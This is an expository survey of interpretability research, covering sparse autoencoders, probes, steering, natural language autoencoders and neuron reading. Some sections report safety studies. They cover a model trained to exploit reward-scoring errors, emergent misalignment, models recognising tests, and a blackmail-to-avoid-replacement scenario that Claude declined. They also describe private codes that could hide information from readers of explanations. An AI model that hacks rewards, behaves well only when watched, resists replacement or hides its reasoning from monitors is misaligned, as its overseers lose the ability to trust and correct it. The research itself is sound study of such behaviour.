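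An SAE can reconstruct such a circle, but its individual latents tend not to show it. With seven atoms, it can give each day its own latent, and the order of the days then appears only in the angles between atoms. With three atoms 120 degrees apart, it can build every day from at most two latents, but it can do the same with all three atoms rotated by 20 degrees. Paulo and Belrose suggest that different training runs might break up such features differently, which would be another source of instability.

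Peng and colleagues reply that curved structure is consistent with separate atomic features. If the strengths of several features vary in a coordinated way, their sum can trace a curve even when their directions are unrelated. Peng's group found small sets of latents that reproduced such curves for dates and colours. This shows that latents can reproduce such curves, but not whether the model uses each curve as one feature or several.

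Language has other structure that a plain list of features leaves out. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, note that the features "2", "1" and "7" have the same sum in any order. They propose that models combine each item with its role, such as first position or grammatical subject, by multiplying a vector for the item with a vector for the role. With simple sentences about 77 occupations, such a formula explained more than 60 per cent of the variance in the language models they tested and more than 90 per cent in the embedding models. An SAE could give each combination its own direction, but it would need 154 atoms for 77 occupations as subject or object, and the list would not show that "actor" as subject and "actor" as object are related.

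### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even if every latent were one of the model's own features, the SAE would describe only part of the activations, and the dominant direction makes that part look larger than it is. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction. If the direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of total variance understates the error outside the direction by a factor of 1/(1 − w). With w = 0.97, as in GPT-2, the factor is about 33.

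Across their models, SAEs with 64 active latents missed 12 to 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction. Removing that direction before training reduced this error by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5 per cent in the other models. Delisle and Tan cite a second study by Engels and colleagues, which found that a linear function of the original activation vector can predict much of an SAE's error. The latents therefore miss some regular structure in the activations, not just noise.

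## Whether the features are useful, 2025 to 2026

An SAE could be useful even if its latents are not the language model's own features. A latent that reliably responds to harmful requests could help flag them, and one that reliably changes the model's output could help control it. But methods that need less compute can do both, and until 2025 few researchers had compared SAEs with good versions of those methods.

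### Classifiers built from latents

The standard way to detect a property such as harmful intent is to train a probe on labelled activation vectors. A probe can also take SAE latents as input. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected latents to help most when the training data are poor, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful quantities should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

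They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The competing probes, which used the activation vectors directly, were logistic regression, logistic regression after PCA, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Most of the tests used Gemma 2 9B.

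With so many classifiers, one can easily win by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined a user who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and asked whether that user's results on new test data improve if SAE probes are among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the user would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and do slightly worse overall. The researchers then made the tasks harder in four ways:

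- Scarce data: the probes had between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- Unbalanced classes: between 5 and 95 per cent of the examples were positive.
- Wrong labels: up to half the training labels were random.
- Changed inputs: for eight tasks, the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement under the first three conditions, and under the fourth they often did worse than logistic regression. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. (The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the test sentences were in French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase.

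Logistic regression gave similar results in some cases that had first looked like successes for sparse autoencoders. One latent responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that the CoLA dataset labels as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from a quarter of the dataset's labels, which suggested that the latent had found real errors. Logistic regression found them too, although the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. Another latent separated human writing from ChatGPT's by responding to punctuation, which revealed that the ChatGPT texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A logistic regression probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when run on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

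A third apparent success depended on the choice of baseline. Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent, but the competing probes still used only the last token. When those probes also used the whole text, through a learned weighting of the tokens, the share fell to 8.7 per cent. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say that promising results like this one kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong baseline, even though they "really wanted SAEs to win".

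### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar result for a practical task. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise prompts from users who want to do harm. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are texts meant to trick the model into complying. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text but asked only for its word count. The final test used datasets, jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

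A linear probe on the activation vectors had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. No single latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents together fitted it well but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. The researchers had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAEs' reconstructions also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original vectors, which shows that the SAEs had lost relevant information.

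This and negative results from other groups led the team to give fundamental SAE research lower priority. Smith and colleagues still saw some use for SAEs, but they no longer expected them to transform interpretability and suspected that the field was "over-invested" in them. They noted that the few successes against proper baselines came mostly from narrow or contrived tasks.

Sam Marks, whose team had used SAE latents to remove gender from a classifier of professions, disputed this reading of the experiment, arguing that even an SAE that divided activations perfectly into meaningful features might not give probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and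 say they became less sure that even an ideal SAE would give better probes. Whatever the reason, the linear probe currently detects harmful requests better and with less compute.

### Steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for detecting and steering on 500 concepts, which they took from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents. For every concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half of them containing the concept. The simplest method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation vector of the negative examples from that of the positive ones:

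w = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

The overlap between a new activation vector and the concept vector w measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of w to the activations steers the model towards the concept.

In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in the concept. Another language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it incorporated the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0, so an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every line but ignores the instruction scores 0.

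The table gives averages over two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of additional weights. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction for both tasks from the labelled examples.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
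| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Poor labels explain most of the SAE's failure at detection. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the latent that best separated the training examples, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, only slightly better than counting words. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering. The linear probe had an even larger gap between the two tasks, ranking among the best methods at detection and among the worst at steering.

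Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer an explanation. Some latents mainly reflect the model's input, while others mainly affect its output. To find the second kind, they compared the tokens that a latent's atom promotes with the latent's effect on generated text. Latents that scored highly on this test steered much better, while those whose activations matched the input were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

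In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used the same idea to challenge AxBench's conclusion. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on Stack Exchange forums. After discarding rare tags and latents with little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches and adjusted the steering strength for each latent. On several forums, the latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

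This narrows the gap, but the two tests are not equivalent. AxBench fixes the concepts in advance, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only those that the SAE matched well. The tags were probably easier concepts too, since prompting scored higher with them. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in products than in research, where it can confirm what a latent does.

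Selecting latents better may improve steering further. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not best on any of several tasks. Latents that point in nearly the same direction as a probe for the target behaviour often steer about equally well, so the paper proposes adding these neighbours to the selection. Feature splitting may have separated them.

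### SAEBench and its audit

Researchers who want to improve SAEs need to know which of two designs is better. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, assembled eight tests for this and ran them on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Two cover reconstruction and automatic labels, and a third measures absorption. The other five ask what the latents can do:

- Sparse probing: can one or a few latents classify a text by a known concept?
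- RAVEL: can changing latents make the model place Paris in Japan while it still knows that people there speak French?
- Unlearning: can suppressing latents remove dangerous knowledge of biology and leave other knowledge intact?
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR): can switching off latents remove an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions?
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP): does switching off the latents for one class damage only the probe for that class?

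Good reconstruction did not predict good results on the other tests. Matryoshka SAEs, which reconstruct slightly worse than their rivals, did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and labels but made most designs worse at separating concepts. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of these tasks. SAEBench therefore compares SAEs with each other, and a high score does not mean that an SAE is the best tool for the task.

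Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the reliability of six of the measures. One check repeated each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The average TPP score with 50 latents switched off was 0.094, but two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 before they could be reliably told apart from a single run of each. For a version of sparse probing based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, a difference of 0.004 to 0.008 was enough.

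In another check, with 500 latents switched off, SCR and TPP scores fell as the SAEs were trained, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features and built a perfect one by hand. At SCR's standard setting, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the trained ones. With 500 latents switched off, SCR scores had a rank correlation of −0.64 with how well the atoms matched the true features, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Sparse probing tracked true quality reasonably well, but on the easiest tasks many SAEs scored almost perfectly even though their atoms matched the features to quite different degrees.

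Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP. Two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs led are therefore unreliable, though their advantage on absorption, which the audit did not examine, remains. A more general problem is that researchers usually compare small variations of one design. When Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, the variants differed by more than chance on only 7 of 34 scores, four of which measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. Some of the reported progress in SAE design may therefore be noise. This fits Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that two years of new designs had brought no statistically significant improvement in probing.

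### Latents that predict mistakes

A latent that is active when a model gets a question wrong might be part of the cause, in which case changing it could correct the answer. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tested this on Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured the model's preference by its margin:

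m = score of the correct answer − score of the strongest wrong answer

The model answers correctly when m is positive. An intervention that raises m from −2 to −0.5 has a large effect but leaves the answer wrong.

Latents predicted errors, but a latent can do so for uninteresting reasons, for instance because it responds to the letter A and the model often wrongly chooses A. The researchers therefore asked each question in several formats and with the answers in different orders, and discarded latents that depended heavily on the format, letter, order or topic. They selected 77 of the remaining latents, then switched them off, set them to their average or raised them.

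When Nourbakhsh and colleagues changed latents on the question or the answer options, the margin moved further and more wrong answers became right than when they changed randomly chosen active latents. But few answers changed. The same latent could also push the model towards the right answer in one format and away from it in another, so it cannot serve as a general correction. They conclude that the latents reflect competition between answers in a particular context rather than a mechanism that produces errors.

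They also tested an adaptation of HalluSAE, an earlier method that selects latents by their direct effect on the answer scores. The adaptation moved the margin more but did not significantly increase corrections, and 95.5 per cent of the latents it relied on failed the checks for format and topic. A latent can predict errors and strongly affect the output without explaining why the model is wrong.

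### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

In all these tests, the researchers knew in advance what they were looking for. *Position*, a paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues that appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2026, argues that this is why SAEs did badly. If the concept is known, someone can label examples and train a probe, or ask the model in a prompt. An SAE needs no labels, so it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. According to the paper, the existing negative results come from work on known concepts, and the positive results come from searches for unknown ones.

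Smith and colleagues had one such experience while comparing harmful and harmless prompts. They noticed that one of the best latents for telling the two apart responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting punctuation. They corrected the dataset before training their probes, so the linear probe's near-perfect score was partly due to the SAE. They think they could have found the problem by other means with more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues had found a similar one by using logistic regression.

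*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs to generate hypotheses for social science. The researchers train an SAE on vectors that represent whole texts, such as news headlines. They select the latents that best predict an outcome, such as how many readers click, and have a language model describe each one in words. They then test on further texts whether the descriptions themselves predict the outcome. On real datasets, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as competing methods, and it needed a tenth to a hundredth of the computation of recent methods based on language models. The findings don't depend on whether the embedding model itself uses the latents as features, because the final test involves only the descriptions, the texts and the outcome.

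The evidence from audits of language models is more mixed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and analysis of the training data. But Marks later noted that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, also worked well for finding the answer in the training data. He took this mainly to mean that such audits need interpretability less than he had thought.

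OpenAI used SAEs to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared GPT-4o's latents before and after such training. One latent that became more active represented a "toxic persona". Steering with it could produce or suppress the behaviour, and its activity helped predict which models were misaligned. The SAE allowed researchers to find this persona without guessing beforehand that one was involved. Once researchers know about the behaviour, however, simpler tools can also control it. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) used difference in means to find a direction for misalignment in a smaller model, and removing it also suppressed the behaviour in other fine-tuned versions of that model.

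Anthropic also used this kind of comparison before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. As described in the model's system card, its researchers looked for latents whose activity on prompts designed to reveal misbehaviour had increased over training. Several represented fake or suspicious content, which suggested that the model behaved well partly because it recognised when it was being tested.

In biology, researchers often do not know which concepts a model has learned, so labels are scarce. Elana Simon and James Zou's *InterPLM* (2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2, a model of protein sequences. It found up to 2,548 latents per layer that matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites, compared with at most 46 neurons. Neurons are a weak baseline, but a probe would have required a list of concepts to test.

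### A search vocabulary from a neural network

SAEs also have a use in text search that does not depend on anyone reading the latents. Many search programs use a neural network to turn each document into one vector and return the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Older programs count matching words with a formula called BM25, which gives rare words more weight. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, combined the two:

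1. Run an existing search network on a document and keep the vector for every token.
2. Convert each vector into 16 active latents with an SAE that has 32,768 in total.
3. Add up each latent's activations over the document and take the square root.
4. Apply BM25, with latents in place of words and these values in place of word counts.

For a collection of N documents, of which n contain a given term, the weight of the term is

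log((N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5))

In a collection of a million documents, a latent active in ten has a weight of 11.5, and one active in half of them has a weight of 0. This weighting works because a few latents are very common and many are rare, as with words.

The SAE was trained only to reconstruct vectors from general web text, with no examples of queries and matching documents. On both single-vector networks tested, the method still found relevant documents better than the networks' own similarity scores did. It also matched or beat comparable versions of SPLADE, which needs special training to assign weights to words. The gain was especially large on LIMIT, a test designed to expose the weaknesses of single vectors. The best single-vector models find fewer than 10 per cent of the right documents there among their first 20 results, but ordinary BM25, the simplest of these methods, finds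 more than 95 per cent.

### What researchers disagree about

Adrià Garriga-Alonso has published several criticisms of SAEs, but he writes in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that giving up on them is an overcorrection. Marks agrees with critics that SAEs are more like clustering methods than a procedure for finding a model's true directions. This doesn't trouble him much, because he never thought interpretability had to be complete or exact to be useful. He accepts that people who hoped for a full and accurate inventory of a model's features have good reason to be disappointed.

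Marks also attributes only about 35 per cent of the expected value of interpretability to finding unanticipated problems, and more to cases where the problem is known but no data isolate it. His example is the classifier that confused profession with gender. The training labels could not separate the two, but his team repaired the classifier by switching off latents. Here too, someone later found that a simpler method, deleting gendered words from the biographies, did well. Marks says this makes him less confident that the SAE method will work on harder cases, where deleting a few words would not be enough, but he still expects interpretability to have its clearest advantage there.

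## Autoencoders whose code is written language, 2026

SAE latents have no names until someone reads the texts that activate them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic tried to avoid this step by using English text as the code. They trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and a second to rebuild the vector from the description. Slava Chalnev had independently developed nearly the same method in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, and found that the descriptions were often plausible but were usually guesses about the surrounding text.

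### From a vector to text and back

Both halves of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) start as copies of the language model under study. The encoder, or verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. At one position in the prompt, the program inserts the activation vector in place of a token's usual vector. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages, called the explanation. The decoder, or reconstructor, keeps only the model's layers up to the one that produced the vector. It reads the explanation, and a learned linear map turns its last activation vector into the reconstruction. Training minimises

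L = average of ‖x − R(t)‖²

where x is the activation vector, scaled to length 1, t is the explanation and R is the reconstructor.

Plain copies don't work, because the verbaliser wasn't trained on inputs with such a vector in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that broke off at a random point and list the features a language model would probably use to predict the next token. They trained the verbaliser to write these lists from the vector at the end of each passage, and the reconstructor to produce the vector from the list. This warm start gave an explained variance of 30 to 40 per cent.

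The two models then train together on the round trip. Gradient descent works for the reconstructor but not for the verbaliser, whose output consists of discrete words. A small change in the verbaliser's weights can make "rabbit" slightly more likely than "mouse", but the reconstructor still receives one whole word or the other. The VQ-VAE copies the gradient past a similar choice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each finished text:

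1. Sample several explanations of the same vector.
2. Reconstruct the vector from each one and measure the squared error.
3. Make explanations with a below-average error more likely and the others less likely.
4. Update the reconstructor on the same explanations by gradient descent.

If the errors are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the average is 0.35, so the first two explanations become more likely. For NLAs trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, explained variance reached 60 to 80 per cent.

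### Why the text stays readable

Nothing in this loss requires an explanation to be true, or even to be English. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this with an argument much like the one about the matrix G in a linear autoencoder. Let σ be a rule that exchanges texts one for one, for example by swapping "rabbit" and "mouse" everywhere. If the verbaliser V applies σ to everything it writes and the reconstructor undoes it before reading, the two changes cancel:

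R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(x)))) = R(V(x))

Every reconstruction stays the same, but a person reading the explanation now identifies the wrong animal. Even a perfect reconstruction score can't rule this out.

The explanations are readable mainly because the warm start means the verbaliser already writes ordinary English when training begins, and a KL penalty keeps its word choice close to that starting point. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs produced garbled text even as the explained variance rose. A length limit of under 500 tokens also prevents the verbaliser from copying a long passage in full, though it sometimes quotes whole sentences.

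Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The explained variance fell only slightly, so most of the information did not depend on exact wording. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) did find private codes in artificial data where every fact was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on false statements. When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while true statements kept their effect.

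### What a reader can learn from the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested explanations in five settings where they knew something the vector should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. For example, the score for Opus 4.6 on a set of classification questions rose from 83 to 86 per cent. The Opus NLA had the lowest explained variance of the three but did best on four of the five tests. A language model given the original text would probably have done well on all five, so the tests measure progress in training rather than whether an NLA is needed.

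In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues ran similar tests on the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Using only the explanation, another language model picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. It correctly answered 79 to 86 per cent of questions about the text's topic, grammar and similar properties.

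Longer training doesn't always improve an NLA's explanations. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps. Results on every test improved over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but explanations became less likely to mention how the model had solved a maths problem or to reveal when a book was written.

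### Changing a rhyme by editing the explanation

Attribution graphs had shown Claude 3.5 Haiku planning the word "rabbit" in a couplet about a carrot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the couplet's first line to Opus 4.6. At the line break, the explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, but it also quoted phrases that were not in the prompt, such as "Wearing my white jacket".

To test whether the rabbit was real, they edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into vectors, and the researchers added the difference Δ to Claude's own activation vector at the line break:

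x′ = x + α‖x‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

With α at 0.5 or above, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole vector with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

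The experiment shows that the explanation's wording corresponds to directions that affect the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that Claude had planned "rabbit", because adding a direction for "mouse" might promote that word whatever the plan was. A second experiment addressed this problem by using an edit that did not name the desired answer. A user asked Claude for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and steered with the difference. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector.

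Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured what Claude believed about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the added vector may simply act like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The result would then show that this part of the activations influences the answer, but not that it represents a belief. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers apparently could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

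### Suspicion that Claude does not voice

Developers want to know whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined without mentioning a test, but one of the autoencoder's explanations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then sampled 50 random tokens per transcript and counted a transcript as suspicious if any of the 50 explanations referred to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of transcripts were suspicious, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never voiced suspicion. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the share of suspicious transcripts was 26 per cent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1 per cent in real conversations.

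The researchers could not directly check what Claude believed, so they tried to change it. Steering Claude towards or away from the idea of being tested moved the measure in the expected direction, and rewriting prompts to look more realistic tended to lower it. These checks are sensible, but Šekrst and Geld note that activations that only record how artificial a prompt looks could produce the same results. The measure also missed suspicion that Claude expressed openly in the blackmail test, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

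### Finding a hidden motive

The auditing benchmark reused a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit scoring errors. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover this motive. Agents with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAE latents revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them. The researchers had trained both the SAE and the NLA on general text only.

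The success rate was still low, and it depended on the layer. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's habits but not the motive. The advantage also disappeared when agents' searches were limited to the training data that described the scoring errors, because search alone then worked well.

### Invented details

NLA explanations are much more reliable about themes than about details. In the original figures for Opus 4.6, given in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026), 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28 per cent for named entities and 24 per cent for other details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading explanations for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens, because true claims recur more often than false ones. On average, deleting a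 true claim also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so they had expected training to reduce invention, but it stayed roughly constant.

In the four released NLAs, Lek and colleagues found that the source text either contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 per cent of claims. When they trained their own NLAs on three open models, this share rose as reconstruction improved.

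Zhang and Turner showed that reconstruction depends little on truth by asking Claude to write false descriptions for the warm start. The resulting NLA explained 68 per cent of the variance, compared with 70 per cent for an ordinary one, although only 0.7 per cent of its claims were plausible. The ordinary NLA's claims were also mostly implausible, with the plausible share falling from 21 to 7.6 per cent during reinforcement learning. A false statement can still help the reconstructor if it varies with the text. In another run, every warm-start description ended with the same call for the destruction of Carthage, and training removed this sentence within 100 steps because a sentence that never changes uses up tokens without helping the reconstructor.

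Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in explanations from the released Qwen NLA, one at a time, and found that only about 2 per cent of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. This is a lower bound, since a similar test detected a topic known to be in the vector only 28 per cent of the time. The reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the explanation's general subject.

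Two groups have tried to change the reward. One of them, Lek and colleagues, notes that a correct explanation can fail to earn any reward. Suppose a vector of length 1 is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that rules out up and down leaves two opposite directions that average to zero, so the best guess has the same expected squared error as it would without the explanation. Their Flow-NLA instead rewards explanations that help recover the vector from a noisy copy. If the copy shows that the vector points either right or up, the same explanation identifies the direction as right. Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth in unsupported claims.

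Bazzani and Mossing had a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones. This substantially improved accuracy when they did it only for the last 50 steps of training, but the explanations became vague when they did it throughout.

### Reading the vector or guessing

The verbaliser is a full language model, so it might infer things that the vector does not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace a claim in its output to any part of the vector, but they argue that a verbaliser given only one vector has less opportunity to draw new conclusions than a model that can read the whole conversation.

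They also see an advantage over activation oracles, which are earlier models trained to answer questions about activation vectors using questions with known answers. A question such as "Is the user Russian?" suggests an answer to the oracle, whereas an NLA receives no such cue. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that many of the oracles' apparent successes came from paraphrasing nearby text.

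The best evidence that NLAs detect more than what is in the text comes from models trained to conceal a particular word. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activation vectors from the altered model's and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

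Denamganaï's results are less encouraging. Denamganaï had a language model pick a true description of a conversation from close variants with one or two false claims, and measured how much of the gap to a perfect score closed when the model read the right explanation instead of one from another conversation. The Qwen NLA's explanations closed 12 per cent of the gap and the Gemma NLA's about 25 per cent, while reading the transcript closed 92 to 100 per cent. The explanations were much better at showing which conversation they came from. Private codes did not account for the failure. The Gemma reconstructor could use Qwen's explanations as well as Qwen's own reconstructor could, although Gemma's explanations favoured the Gemma reconstructor in one version of the test.

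A second test was to detect whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The transcript does not reveal this, but a linear probe could detect it from the activation vector. Reading the explanation closed at most 8 per cent of the gap to the probe's performance, so the explanation left out some of the information in the vector.

### Cost

Reinforcement learning for the Gemma-3-27B NLA took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation vector, which makes it impractical to cover more than about ten thousand tokens of a transcript. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of explanations by averaging neighbouring vectors. Averaging made it easier to detect that a model had invented a result, because the signal ran through the whole invented passage, but it made a secret word harder to find, because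 that signal was concentrated at one token.

### What an SAE offers instead

An SAE's dictionary is fixed after training, so a concept without its own latent can appear only as a mixture of other latents. An NLA can describe a new combination in a sentence, as it did with the motive behind the chocolate recipes, but its warm start determines what kinds of things it describes and in what style.

SAE latents need labels, which can be wrong, but people can test a label on thousands of texts because the latent is computed with the same formula each time. They can also switch off that latent alone. An NLA explanation needs no label, but each new explanation makes new claims that need checking. Claims about the input are easy to check against the text, while claims about the model's reasoning need another method. In one audit, a faulty tool returned 492, but Claude reported the correct answer,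 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that Claude had relied on an answer it worked out earlier, and an attribution graph supported this.

The two methods can also be combined. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a verbaliser SAE atoms instead of activation vectors, and it sometimes wrote a reasonable label. They describe the experiment as very unscientific and do not know why it works.

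## The case for reading neurons directly, 2026

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and natural language autoencoders are all networks trained to help interpret another network. Researchers turned to them because a network's own neurons seemed too jumbled to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the AI company Goodfire published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons are readable and that researchers had misread the best-known evidence to the contrary. In November, two groups published more detailed studies of neurons.

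### The neuron for cats and cars

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of its neurons, 4e:55, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Cammarata, Chris Olah and others also described a circuit in which a car detector fed into a group of dog neurons. They thought the network was saving space by storing the car signal among unrelated neurons, which they called superposition.

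*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news account of the essay, explains how such a mistake could arise. Researchers often studied a neuron by having a program generate the image that activates it most. InceptionV1's training images include many cats and dogs, so the program tended to add whiskers and fur that the neuron did not depend on. Cammarata's team kept the generated images closer to real ones and looked for images that suppress the neuron. They found that 4e:55 responds to V shapes, including foxes' pointed faces, flames and the water jets of a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

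Under the new interpretation, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, including cars seen from the front. Cammarata adds that no later neuron recovers the car signal from this combination, although the superposition explanation requires one. He does not know of another published circuit of this kind.

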